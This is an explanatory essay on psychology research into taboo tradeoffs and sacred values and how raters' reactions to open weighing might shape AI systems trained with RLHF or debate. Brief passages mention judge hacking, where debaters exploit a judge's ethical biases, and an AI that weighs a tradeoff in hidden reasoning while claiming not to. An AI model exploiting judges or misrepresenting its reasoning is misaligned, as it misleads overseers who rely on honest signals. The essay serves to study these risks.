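# Taboo Tradeoffs and Sacred Values in Human Judgment of AI Arguments

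## Sacred values, tradeoffs and the human judge in AI training

A taboo tradeoff is an open comparison between something a community holds sacred, such as a human life, and something ordinary, such as money. Psychologists have studied reactions to such comparisons since the 1990s, and a common reaction is anger at whoever makes them. Developers train many AI systems on human judgments of their answers. If the people judging dislike such comparisons, training could steer AI systems away from making them, even where they are correct and useful.

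Suppose a hospital has $1,000,000 and can spend it on a transplant for one child or on other care. An administrator asks two AI systems for advice. One answer compares the lives that each use would save and recommends the use that saves more. The other answer is that nobody can put a price on a child, so the hospital should pay for the transplant. Someone then has to pick the better answer.

The first answer contains open weighing, meaning that it explicitly compares a sacred value with something else. This doesn't depend on its conclusion, and an answer that counted the lives and still recommended the transplant would also contain open weighing. The second answer also determines what happens to the other patients, since the hospital can spend the million only once, but it leaves them out of the argument.

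The case adapts an experimental scenario from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000). In the original, an administrator had to decide whether to spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on better equipment and higher salaries to attract doctors. The case here replaces the equipment with life-saving care, which makes it harder to classify.

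### Sacred and protected values

Tetlock and his co-authors define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods or exchange it for them. Their examples include faith in God, but also secular values such as racial equality and, for radical libertarians, individual autonomy. The definition concerns what people declare, which the authors note may differ from what they actually choose. For example, a hospital may turn down expensive treatments every year in a town where everyone agrees that life is beyond price.

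Two papers from 1997 developed the idea. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) distinguishes two reasons people refuse to compare things. Sometimes they don't know how, because they have no experience of exchanging one for the other. In other cases they feel that the comparison would damage the thing compared, which the paper describes as "to compare is to destroy". For example, if someone works out what a friendship is worth in dollars, others no longer consider them much of a friend.

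Fiske and Tetlock traced the taboo to four ways in which people organise their dealings with each other: sharing within a group, ranking by authority, keeping things even between equals, and pricing in a market. Each has its own rules, and people object when someone applies the rules of one where those of another are expected. Asking for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner at a parent's house breaks the rules in this way, and so does leaving a restaurant without paying. The worst offence, at least in the United States, is to apply market prices to things that people think they should share out of care for each other, such as bodies and basic needs. Cultures differ in which rules they apply to which situations. In much of rural Burkina Faso, neighbours who will happily thresh a man's grain for free would be insulted by an offer of wages, although some of them work for wages elsewhere. Judges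 from different places may therefore react differently to the same AI answer.

The word "explicit" in Fiske and Tetlock's definition of a taboo tradeoff matters a great deal for AI. Societies trade lives against money all the time through road and hospital budgets, mostly without uproar until somebody spells the exchange out. Fiske and Tetlock concluded that officials who have to make such choices will tend to delay them, pass them to someone else or obscure them, and that honest reasoning that makes the tradeoff explicit is "likely to be the least effective strategy". They based this on a theory and pilot data, so it is better read as a prediction than as a measured result. The worry about AI training is the same prediction applied to an AI system answering to a human judge instead of a politician answering to voters.

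Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, defined a protected value as one that a person says may not be traded off however large the benefit. They proposed that such values come from rules about actions ("do not destroy forests") rather than from weighing consequences, which would explain why people who hold them often care little about quantities. Protected values are measured with a questionnaire. In the version Baron and Leshner (2000) used in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students, who called each one either never acceptable, "no matter how great the benefits", or acceptable if the benefits were great enough. Cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest was never acceptable to 58% of them, and eating tuna when the boats kill many dolphins was never acceptable to 28%. Some students who answered "never" changed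 their answer when the interviewer pressed them for counterexamples.

A sacred value belongs to a community and shows in how its members treat people who violate it, while a protected value belongs to an individual and shows in questionnaire answers. The terms overlap, and some researchers use them interchangeably. Tetlock and colleagues call the response to violators moral outrage, and they include in it harsh judgments of character, anger and contempt, and a wish to punish. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, report that scores on a sacred-values questionnaire correlate above 0.76 with measures of outrage, though the two remain distinct. A questionnaire could therefore help identify the judges most likely to be offended by the first hospital answer, but it would not show that they were offended or that they voted against it.

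### Routine, taboo and tragic tradeoffs

A routine tradeoff sets one ordinary good against another, as when a person chooses between a job with better pay and one with a shorter commute. A taboo tradeoff sets a sacred value against an ordinary good. In one of Hanselmann and Tanner's scenarios, the president of a village council can pay for either flood protection or a facelift of the village square. A tragic tradeoff sets two sacred values against each other, as when a manager must choose between improving poor working conditions and cleaning up severe pollution.

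Hanselmann and Tanner asked students in Zurich to rate the difficulty of tragic, routine and taboo tradeoffs from 1 to 7, and analysed the answers of 83 of them. Tragic tradeoffs averaged 5.25 and routine ones 2.89. Taboo tradeoffs were the easiest, at 2.34, because one option looked obviously right, although they felt slightly more unpleasant than routine ones. The students were making the decisions themselves, not judging an argument, so the result applies to people judging AI arguments only by analogy. It suggests that a judge who sees the hospital's choice as taboo may find it easy, and may wonder why an AI system needed a calculation.

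Whether the hospital's choice is taboo depends on what else the money would buy. If it would buy equipment and salaries, as in the original scenario, the choice is between a child's life and an ordinary good, which makes it taboo. If it would pay for care that saves other patients, there are lives on both sides and the tradeoff is tragic. A hurried reader may miss this difference, because the answer mentions a million dollars and a child and can seem to put a price on the child's life even though it is comparing patients. The difference is important because observers in Tetlock's experiments respected long deliberation over a tragic choice but resented it over a taboo one.

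### What a judge does in RLHF, debate and consultancy

In AI training, a judge is the person or model that decides which of two answers or arguments is better. The most familiar setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, raters, typically paid workers, compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Developers use many such records to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Raters affect the language model only through the preferences they record, which in the hospital case means a mark beside one of two answers.

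RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, and by Lambert's account, preference training mainly handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. No program can check whether the hospital should fund the transplant, so the reward for advice on such a question has to come from the judgment of a person or of an AI model standing in for one.

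Debate is a method for questions on which the judge knows less than the AI system. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes it as a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human reads the transcript and declares the winner. In the paper's example about choosing a holiday, one side proposes Bali, the other objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who knew nothing about passports could follow this exchange. The hope is that honest arguments win, because an opponent who knows as much as the liar can point out the lie.

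In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model defended opposite statements about a scientific or technological topic, one true and one false. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. The judge then chose a statement and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100. In a debate like this about the hospital, the side defending the alternative care could hardly make its case without weighing the transplant against other patients' care, but the side defending the transplant could get through the whole debate without mentioning those patients.

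In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. Researchers use consultancy as the baseline for evaluating debate. The consultant defends the correct answer only half the time by design, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which credits the method to Michael and colleagues. The same paper reports that Khan and colleagues found that AI judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a simulation of the signal that raters provide in RLHF.

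RLHF trains directly on the judge's decisions, but a debate verdict affects training only if it is used as a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way of labelling rewards, whereas Carro and colleagues recorded verdicts without training on them. When a verdict becomes a reward, the judge's mistakes enter training too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda counts moral blind spots, along with limited attention and flawed reasoning, among the sources of systematic error in these signals. Irving and Askell feared that debate could make matters worse, because a judge who readily accepts statements that reinforce an ethical bias would reward debaters for making more of them. Researchers now call the exploitation of such weaknesses "judge hacking".

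Raters' random errors cancel out as labels accumulate, but an error that most raters share does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about raters under sustained stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They present the stress effect as an untested hypothesis, but the reasoning about averages applies to any shared bias, which would include a shared dislike of openly weighing sacred values against other things.

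### A simple model of the judge

A short formula helps to keep the quality of an answer apart from the judge's reaction to its weighing. Let the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B be

P(A preferred to B) = σ(qA − qB − λ(tA − tB))

Here q is the quality of an answer, and t is 1 if the answer openly weighs the tradeoff and 0 if it does not. The penalty for weighing, λ, is how much open weighing lowers an answer's standing with the judge, apart from its quality. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The formula is an illustration, and λ has not been measured.

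Suppose hospital answer A weighs the tradeoff, answer B refuses to, and A is better by one unit of quality. With λ = 0, the judge prefers A with probability σ(1), or 73%. With λ = 1, the penalty cancels A's advantage and the probability is 50%. With λ = 2, it falls to σ(−1), or 27%. If both answers weigh the tradeoff, or neither does, λ has no effect and the judge prefers the better answer with probability 73%.

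Judges will differ in λ. If half of a pool have λ = 0 and half have λ = 2, the pool prefers the better answer 50% of the time, so the pooled labels make the two answers look equally good. Hiring more raters from the same pool would only make the estimate of that 50% more precise.

With λ = 0, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of pairwise choices, which developers use to train reward models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that this model only approximates a complicated process, and that the reward it recovers reflects whatever the annotators were responding to. λ is therefore hard to measure, because a record of choices does not show whether an answer lost because it was poor or because it weighed the tradeoff openly. To separate the two, an experimenter would need pairs of answers that differ only in the weighing. Even then, some judges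 may believe that an adviser who weighs lives against a budget gives worse advice, and for them part of the apparent penalty belongs in q.

A single λ is also too crude. It should be close to zero for routine tradeoffs, since people don't mind an AI system comparing salaries with commuting times. For tragic tradeoffs it might be negative, if judges admire careful weighing when lives are at stake on both sides.

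### The links between a reaction and a trained model

A dislike of openly weighing tradeoffs can change how AI systems behave only if four things happen in sequence. The evidence is strongest for the first, and the case for the whole sequence is mostly inference.

1. Judges react to open weighing. Tetlock and colleagues showed such a reaction in people who read about a human administrator. An AI system has no job to lose and no friends to drop it, so the reaction to its answers needs a test of its own.
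2. The reaction changes verdicts. A rater may find the first hospital answer cold and still mark it as the better one. In the formula, this is the question of whether λ is above zero.
3. Verdicts change rewards. RLHF nearly guarantees this, because a reward model learns from the raters' choices. How much changes depends on how many raters share the penalty and on how often one answer in a pair weighs and the other does not.
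4. Rewards change models. The trained system would have to weigh less openly than it did before, including on questions where weighing gave the better answer. RLHF usually penalises a model for drifting far from its starting point, so a small difference in reward might barely show in what the model writes.

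## How observers punish a person for weighing a sacred value

Most of the evidence that openly weighing a sacred value leads to a hostile reaction comes from studies in which people read about someone else's decision and then rated that person. Tetlock and colleagues ran two such experiments for their 2000 paper, along with three others on racial statistics and heretical speculation about the Bible. No participant in these experiments judged an AI system or chose between two arguments.

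### What activists thought of forbidden sales

For the first experiment, which ran from 1991 to 1994, the researchers recruited 127 undergraduates through campus political groups, from the Libertarian Party to the Socialist Workers Party. Ninety held views consistent enough to classify as libertarian (12), conservative (30), liberal (34) or Marxist socialist (14). The students considered 14 kinds of purchase. Five were routine, such as paying for food, a house or a lawyer. The other nine involved paying for something the researchers classed as sacred, such as votes, transplant organs, adoption rights for orphans or a stand-in to serve one's jail sentence.

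The students used seven-point scales to rate whether each purchase should be legal, how angry and upset it made them, and how cruel, irrational or crazy they would find someone willing to permit it. The researchers combined answers like these into an outrage score, which averaged 4.48 for taboo tradeoffs and 2.68 for routine ones.

The average combines groups that reacted very differently. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the taboo tradeoffs, while libertarians showed "scarcely a flicker of annoyance". Libertarians were angry mainly at people who invent harms to third parties to justify regulation. Socialists disliked even the routine purchases more than the other groups did, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying for doctors and lawyers. If raters of AI answers vary in the same way, the penalty for weighing a sacred value will depend on the raters'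 politics as well as on the answer's content.

Some of the disapproval extended to people who had not proposed a taboo tradeoff themselves. The researchers described a campus group that had invited a speaker who favoured letting people buy adoption rights, then asked about a member of the student government who would not oppose funding the group. Students who felt more outrage at the taboo tradeoffs also tended to judge this official more harshly, though the correlations were modest (0.29 and 0.36). An AI answer that presents someone else's case for a taboo tradeoff without endorsing it might therefore attract some of the same disapproval.

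This experiment cannot show whether observers disliked the weighing or the conclusion. A student who thinks votes should never be for sale will object to anyone who would allow it, whether that person thought about it for a month or not at all.

### The hospital director who took his time

The second experiment varied the administrator's conclusion and his thinking separately. Each of 228 participants read one version of the story about Johnny's transplant, with Robert as the administrator. Half of the versions kept equipment and salaries as the alternative to saving Johnny, while the rest made the tradeoff tragic by giving the hospital only one liver and a second patient, a six-year-old who was just as sick.

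The researchers also varied what Robert chose and how easily he decided. In some versions he saw the decision "as an easy one" and made it quickly. In the others he found it very difficult and decided only "after much time, thought, and contemplation". Participants rated the decision on scales such as good or bad, wise or foolish and moral or immoral, and the researchers again combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

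According to the theory behind the experiment, merely considering a taboo tradeoff is an offence. People who consider the exchange even briefly before rejecting it should feel tainted, and may try to make up for it with good deeds, a response called moral cleansing. Observers should get angrier the longer they believe someone considered the exchange, even if that person protects the sacred value in the end. For a tragic tradeoff, longer thought should make observers less angry, because it shows that the person recognizes how much is at stake on both sides.

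| Robert's choice | Outrage after a quick, easy decision | Outrage after a long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

The results fit these predictions about observers. Deliberating for a long time raised average outrage at Robert from 3.23 to 4.48 in the taboo versions and lowered it from 4.37 to 3.18 in the tragic ones. The top row matters most for AI arguments because Robert saves the child there, as most participants wanted, but they still judged him much more harshly if he took a long time to decide.

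### How much of the reaction was about the thinking

Participants cared more about what Robert did than about how long he took. In the taboo versions, outrage averaged 5.41 when he turned Johnny away and 2.45 when he saved him, a difference of about three points. Longer deliberation raised outrage by 1.25 points on average. The increase was 1.92 points when Robert saved Johnny and only 0.57 when he did not, perhaps because people who were already angry at the outcome had less reason to care how he reached it.

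A slow Robert who saves Johnny (3.43) did much better than a quick Robert who doesn't (5.14), so a judge who compared two answers and reacted like these participants would presumably forgive some weighing in an answer with the right conclusion. The weighing would be more likely to decide between two answers that both recommend the transplant. In the hospital example from the previous section, the answer that weighs also recommends against the transplant. If it lost, the recommendation would probably be the main reason, so simply counting how often weighing answers lose would overestimate λ.

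"Outrage" is also a strong word for some of these scores. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the 3.43 given to the Robert who saved Johnny after long thought was still slightly favourable. His score reflects a loss of admiration more than anger. Participants also rated whether Robert should lose his job, whether he deserved punishment and whether they would end a friendship with him over the decision. The Robert who chose the hospital after long thought did worst on these questions, but even he averaged only about 4.1 out of 7.

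The researchers also changed two things at once. The slow Robert took longer and found the choice hard. Participants may have minded the second more than the first, since a man who struggles to put a child's life above staff salaries seems tempted by the salaries. Hanselmann and Tanner's students found taboo choices the easiest of all, so many observers would expect to find such a choice easy themselves. If Robert's struggle caused the reaction, an AI answer might avoid much of it, because an AI system can write a careful comparison in seconds without expressing any struggle.

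Participants also never read Robert's reasoning; they learn only that he thought about the tradeoff. An AI answer that weighs the options openly shows its reasoning. The experiment doesn't show whether this would offend readers more, because it spells out the exchange, or less, because it can mention the patients who would otherwise go without care.

Each participant read only one version of Robert's story, whereas a rater usually sees two answers side by side. Someone who read both the quick and the slow versions might notice that Robert saved the child in each and decide that the difference was unimportant. Only about 28 people read each of the eight versions, and direct replications are hard to find. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and the comparison of 3.43 with 1.51 should carry less weight than a replicated result would.

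### Jurors and corporate risk analysis

Mock jurors are a closer analogy to raters, because they have to return a verdict. Interest in them began with real cases. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and are added to the victims' compensation. A drunk driver had hit a Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and the six people inside suffered severe burns. A company memo had put the benefit of preventing such fires at no more than $2.40 per vehicle, and moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

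Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, argued that juries in such cases punish companies for having done a risk analysis at all. The Malibu verdict is weak evidence for that because GM's analysis was bad. It valued a life at about $200,000, while a value of $7 million would have been in line with the economics literature at the time of the trial. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) calculated that the higher value would have made the safety benefit about $77 per vehicle. Jurors who thought GM valued life too low were therefore right by economists' standards.

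The 2000 experiment removed this problem by varying the quality of the analysis. Viscusi gave 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of a case about a car company. In the main versions, the company had decided against changing an electrical system, which would have prevented ten expected deaths at a cost of $40 million, or $4 million per life. The courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since altered the design. Participants read standard jury instructions, said whether they would award punitive damages, and named an amount.

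In one version the company did no analysis. It thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one. In another it compared the cost with the lives at stake and valued each life at $800,000, the size of the compensation award. In a third it used $3 million, the figure the US road-safety regulator used at the time.

Regulators derive such figures from what people accept in exchange for small risks. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for a job with a one in 10,000 chance of death, the group receives $9.1 million for one expected death. The company in the third version followed the regulator's method, under which it was right to reject a change that cost $4 million per life saved.

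Viscusi later tested two more versions on another 206 people. In one, a staff engineer had done an analysis that the company never used. In the other, the company explained that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and other improvements, and that it had chosen design changes that might save more lives for less money.

| What participants read about the company | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
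|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis with a life valued at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis with a life valued at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis done but never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis with an explanation of its benefits | 76% | $1 million |

A sound analysis did not protect the company from punishment. Viscusi wrote in the abstract of a discussion paper that analyses "boost the frequency" of punitive damages, but wrote in the published abstract only that even sound analyses did not reduce it. The figures support the more careful wording, because 85% of participants favoured punishment when the story included no analysis, which left little room for an increase.

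The unused analysis is most like Robert's long deliberation before saving Johnny. It had no effect on the design, yet the median award was three times the award against a company that had done no analysis. The comparison is between two separate samples, so it is suggestive at best.

The experiment is also confounded, because participants may have punished companies for what they knew rather than for comparing lives with money. The company without an analysis believed that the risk was small, whereas the companies with one had estimated the expected deaths and gone ahead. Many people, and much of the law, treat knowingly accepting a death as worse than failing to foresee it.

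Viscusi favours another likely explanation for the jump from $3.5 million to $10 million. Participants had little to guide them in choosing a dollar figure, so the company's own value for a life may have become an anchor they felt they had to exceed. It is not obvious that a taboo on pricing lives would make people angrier at a higher price.

Dollar awards are a poor measure of anger. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003), a review of a book that collects Viscusi's research with related studies, describes a study in which people rated ten accident cases. The researchers drew random groups of 12 and compared the groups' median answers. The medians correlated between groups at 0.86 to 0.89 for outrage and the wish to punish, but at only 0.42 for dollar awards. Raters who choose between two AI answers don't set a dollar amount, so the share of participants who voted to punish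 is more relevant for predicting their choices. That share barely changed with the company's analysis unless the company also defended the analysis.

### Other explanations, and Exxon's funding

The Stanford Law Review published the study and invited comments on it. In one of them, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun accepted Viscusi's findings for the sake of argument but questioned his explanation. Viscusi had attributed the findings to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. MacCoun pointed out that a test for hindsight bias has to compare people who know the outcome with people who don't, but all of Viscusi's participants knew about the accident and differed only in what they had read about the company's reasons. MacCoun thought several explanations remained possible, including a conflict between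 the values built into risk analysis and ordinary ideas about justice and blame. That explanation is close to the idea of a taboo tradeoff, though the experiment did not test it against the others.

Feigenson also doubted that jurors are mistaken when they depart from cost-benefit analysis. They may believe that a company should take every reasonable precaution, including some that cost a little more than they save. In another of Viscusi's experiments, an airline declined a $2,000 repair that would have prevented expected losses of $1,500, and 84% of lay participants voted for punitive damages. About 30% of roughly 90 judges did the same, and that share was 69% in the version where 290 people died. Feigenson argued that if that many judges set the economic test aside, something else may properly guide such awards.

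The funding of this research has also drawn criticism. Exxon, which faced about $5 billion in punitive damages after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, helped pay for a 1998 study by Hastie and Viscusi that recommended having judges rather than juries set such awards. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert (1999) vouched for Hastie's integrity and thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the study because of its funding. Lempert worried that a company can distort the overall picture by choosing what to fund, even if every study is sound, and that law reviews seldom put social science through peer review. Lempert was writing about the 1998 study and not the risk-analysis experiment, but that experiment appears in the later book, which, according to Feigenson, acknowledges partial sponsorship by ExxonMobil. Feigenson refused to prejudge the book on that basis but found some of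 its interpretations slanted and Viscusi the least temperate of its contributors.

The experiment is also a poor guide to how often real juries punish. Feigenson cites a study of verdicts from 1988 to 1990 in which juries awarded punitive damages in 8.6% of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won, far below the 85% in Viscusi's baseline version. Real cases differ from the experiment in many ways, including that jurors hear a defence and discuss the evidence. Feigenson also describes an experiment with more than 500 mock juries, in which 83% of the juries that awarded punitive damages settled on more than their median member had wanted before the discussion. This result counts against Lempert's hope that discussion would reduce jurors' biases. It also suggests that discussion among raters might not soften a reaction that most of them share.

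### Objections to comparing two acceptable policies

In a separate line of research, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested whether people dislike open comparison even when neither option is objectionable. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. Some participants read that the director would print the precautions on doctors' badges, and others that the director would hang posters in treatment rooms. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to one method or the other to find out which worked better. On a scale of appropriateness from 1 to 5, participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

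The director compares two safety measures and no money is involved, so this is not a taboo tradeoff. If the finding holds, though, observers might penalize an AI answer just for treating two ways of saving lives as open to comparison.

Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in six of seven non-medical subjects, including self-driving cars and retirement plans. The exception was basic income. Healthcare professionals objected about as strongly as lay people. In the four studies where the researchers coded participants' explanations, 24% of those who had read about an experiment complained that the decision-maker was "playing with lives", treating people as guinea pigs, or doing something similar. Only one of the 791 people who had read about a single untested policy made that complaint, even though the patients in both cases faced the same uncertainty. Of all participants, 9.5% believed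 that experts already knew, or should know, which option was best. People who believe this lose confidence in an expert who admits to being unsure, as an AI often has to do when it compares options.

In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) disputed Meyer's statistical analysis. Suppose that 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that assigns one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%, even though none of them object to experiments themselves. Because each of Meyer's participants rated only one option, comparing average ratings could not rule out that people objected to the experiment only because it included an option they found unacceptable.

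Dietvorst and colleagues therefore estimated how people would have rated whichever policy they liked less. They paired ratings from the original data using a correlation they measured in 99 new participants. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the less-liked policy averaged 3.44 and the experiment 3.48, so the aversion disappeared. They criticized the other two scenarios, about the hospital director and a doctor comparing blood-pressure drugs, for a different reason. In the experiment version, the director knows about two safeguards but gives each patient only one, for no stated reason, and participants might reasonably have objected to that. In the other versions, participants hear of only one safeguard.

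The same doubt applies to AI answers. When an AI openly weighs a tradeoff, it also reveals the alternative, and a judge may dislike that alternative more than the weighing.

Meyer and colleagues did not accept that the re-analysis had corrected an error. Heck, Meyer and two co-authors then ran five preregistered studies in which the same people rated both the policies and the experiment, according to the abstract reprinted in *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020). They reported that people object to experiments even when they approve of the policies being compared. This result answers the statistical criticism but not the criticism of the scenarios.

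In 2023 Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis repeated one of the original studies and got the same result, then ran six variations with mixed or null results. They concluded that the effect was "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the variations had changed too many things at once. Participants in the variations read long descriptions of several hospitals and rated each on six measures, rather than rating a single decision once, and they may have stopped paying attention. Developers collect quick single verdicts and long multi-part ratings from people who judge AI answers, so a real aversion could appear in one kind of data but not the other.

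## What open weighing tells a judge about the speaker

Tetlock's participants judged Robert more harshly for thinking for a long time before he saved Johnny, perhaps because they treated the delay as evidence about his character. If he had to compare a child's life with staff salaries before choosing the child, he may have been willing to choose the salaries if the sum were large enough. An observer who reasons this way concludes that a person who makes such calculations would be disloyal for enough money, and relies on them less in future because someone might offer that much.

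In ordinary life, people seem to judge others by whether they weigh a request before agreeing to it. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of asking a colleague to proofread a paper. A colleague who agrees immediately makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has.

Trust is a judgment about the speaker, but a judge of AI answers is supposed to assess the argument. A judge may distrust an adviser who compares lives with money and still think the comparison is correct. Most of the research measured trust in a person, so it is better evidence about whether judges react to open weighing than about whether the reaction changes their verdicts.

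### The envelope game

Hoffman and his co-authors modeled the inference as a game between two players who may meet many times. In each round, player 1 receives a sealed envelope containing the size of the temptation to betray player 2, which is usually small and occasionally large. Player 1 chooses whether to look inside, then whether to cooperate. Player 2 sees both choices and either continues the relationship or ends it.

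In an invented example of the game, each player earns 1 point per round from cooperation. The temptation to betray is small in 90% of rounds and large in the rest. Player 1 gets 2 points for betraying when the temptation is small and 30 when it is large, and player 2 loses 20 points either way. Unless player 2 leaves, there is a 90% chance of another round, so a lasting relationship runs for ten rounds on average and is worth 10 points to each player.

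The table gives the average total for player 1, then for player 2.

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 leaves after any look or betrayal | Player 2 leaves only after a betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Looks, then always cooperates | 1, 1 | 10, 10 |
| Looks, and cooperates only if the temptation is small | 3.9, −1.1 | 20.5, −5.8 |
| Always betrays | 4.8, −20 | 4.8, −20 |

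If player 2 tolerates looking, player 1 does best by looking in every round and waiting for the large temptation. Player 1 then earns 20.5 points and player 2 loses 5.8. If player 2 leaves anyone who looks, player 1 does best by never looking, and both earn 10. The threat to leave even a partner who looked and then cooperated makes looking unprofitable, though carrying it out seems harsh.

In general, let a be player 1's payoff from cooperating, w the chance of another round, p the chance of a small temptation, and c_l and c_h the small and large temptations. Cooperating without looking is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone, if

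a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h

Here that means 10 ≥ 4.8, which is true. Cooperating after looking is an equilibrium only if a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h, which fails because 10 is less than 30. The conditions differ because a player who doesn't look faces only the average temptation, while a player who looks will sometimes know that the temptation is the large one.

The same conditions determine when calculating should not reduce trust. If the large temptation were worth only 8 points, player 1 would cooperate even after seeing it, so player 2 would have no reason to mind the looking. Player 2 would also have no reason to mind if they lost only 5 points from a betrayal, because they would then gain on average even from a partner who gave in to large temptations.

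Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, starting from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies for each of 50 values of a. Depending on the payoffs and the starting mixture, the populations settled on cooperation without looking, cooperation in which looking did no harm, or no cooperation. A feeling that looking is wrong could therefore spread without anyone understanding its purpose.

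They suggested that disgust at taboo tradeoffs works this way, keeping people away from partners who might sell what they ought to protect. If so, we should find taboos where temptations are large but rare and betrayal does serious harm, as with selling a child or betraying a country. They acknowledged that they had not yet shown this.

### How well the game fits an AI answer

The envelope contains a cost or benefit to player 1, which limits what the game can explain. Hoffman and colleagues point out that voters want politicians to consider the likely deaths before starting a war, but not the effect on their own chances of re-election. An AI system that compares one patient's life with other patients' lives is counting costs to others. By this account, a judge should distrust it only if they suspect it serves someone who gains from the saving, such as the hospital's finance department. Robert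 is a less clear case, because the money he might have kept would have paid for his own hospital's staff.

The game also assumes that player 1 can't look in secret. That is plausible for people, who may reveal that they looked by hesitating or asking questions. But an AI system can weigh a tradeoff in reasoning that the judge never sees and then write that no one can put a price on a child. Its refusal is therefore poor evidence that it did not weigh the tradeoff, although judges may respond to the refusal as they would to a person's.

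*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) presents a model of signalling in which an act can win trust even if it benefits nobody, because it shows that the person was willing to sacrifice something. A hospital director who refuses to consider money may suffer for it later, when the budget runs out. An AI system loses nothing by the same refusal, so a careful judge should infer very little from it.

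### Experiments on people who check the cost

In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in two experiments with economic games. In the first, participants could check the exact cost of cooperating before deciding. In the second, the researchers recorded how long participants spent considering the cost. Participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they had decided. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more, and those cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

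The evidence has since weakened. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated one result from each of 26 published experiments, including this one. Their replication of this experiment had 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as failed. Since the project tested only one result per paper, the original paper's other results could still hold.

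Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran a larger test of the cost-checking design, with 1,306 pairs of participants. One member of each pair, the helper, had 10 pence and could spend some of it to help a player whom someone else had cheated. Helping would cost between nothing and 10 pence, and the helper could check the exact cost before deciding. The other member, the observer, then received 10 pence and chose how much to send to the helper. The researchers tripled this amount, and the helper decided what share to return. The amount sent measured the observer's trust in the helper.

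Observers who could see the helper's decision process sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who had not checked the cost and 60.6% to those who had. The gap was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant (p = 0.13), although a planned Bayesian analysis favoured a real difference. Among participants who had understood the rules well, the gap was larger (68.3% against 62.7%) and just significant. Helpers behaved as if observers would penalise them for checking, since 78% checked the cost when observers could not see them and 69% did when observers could.

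Another of their experiments is closer to the hospital answer. Helpers knew that helping would cost 5 pence but could check how much the cheated player would gain. Observers sent 61.5% to helpers who checked and 63.1% to those who did not, not a significant difference. Checking the benefit to someone else therefore reduced trust in helpers little, if at all. Nor did observers significantly penalise people for calculating before they punished a cheat.

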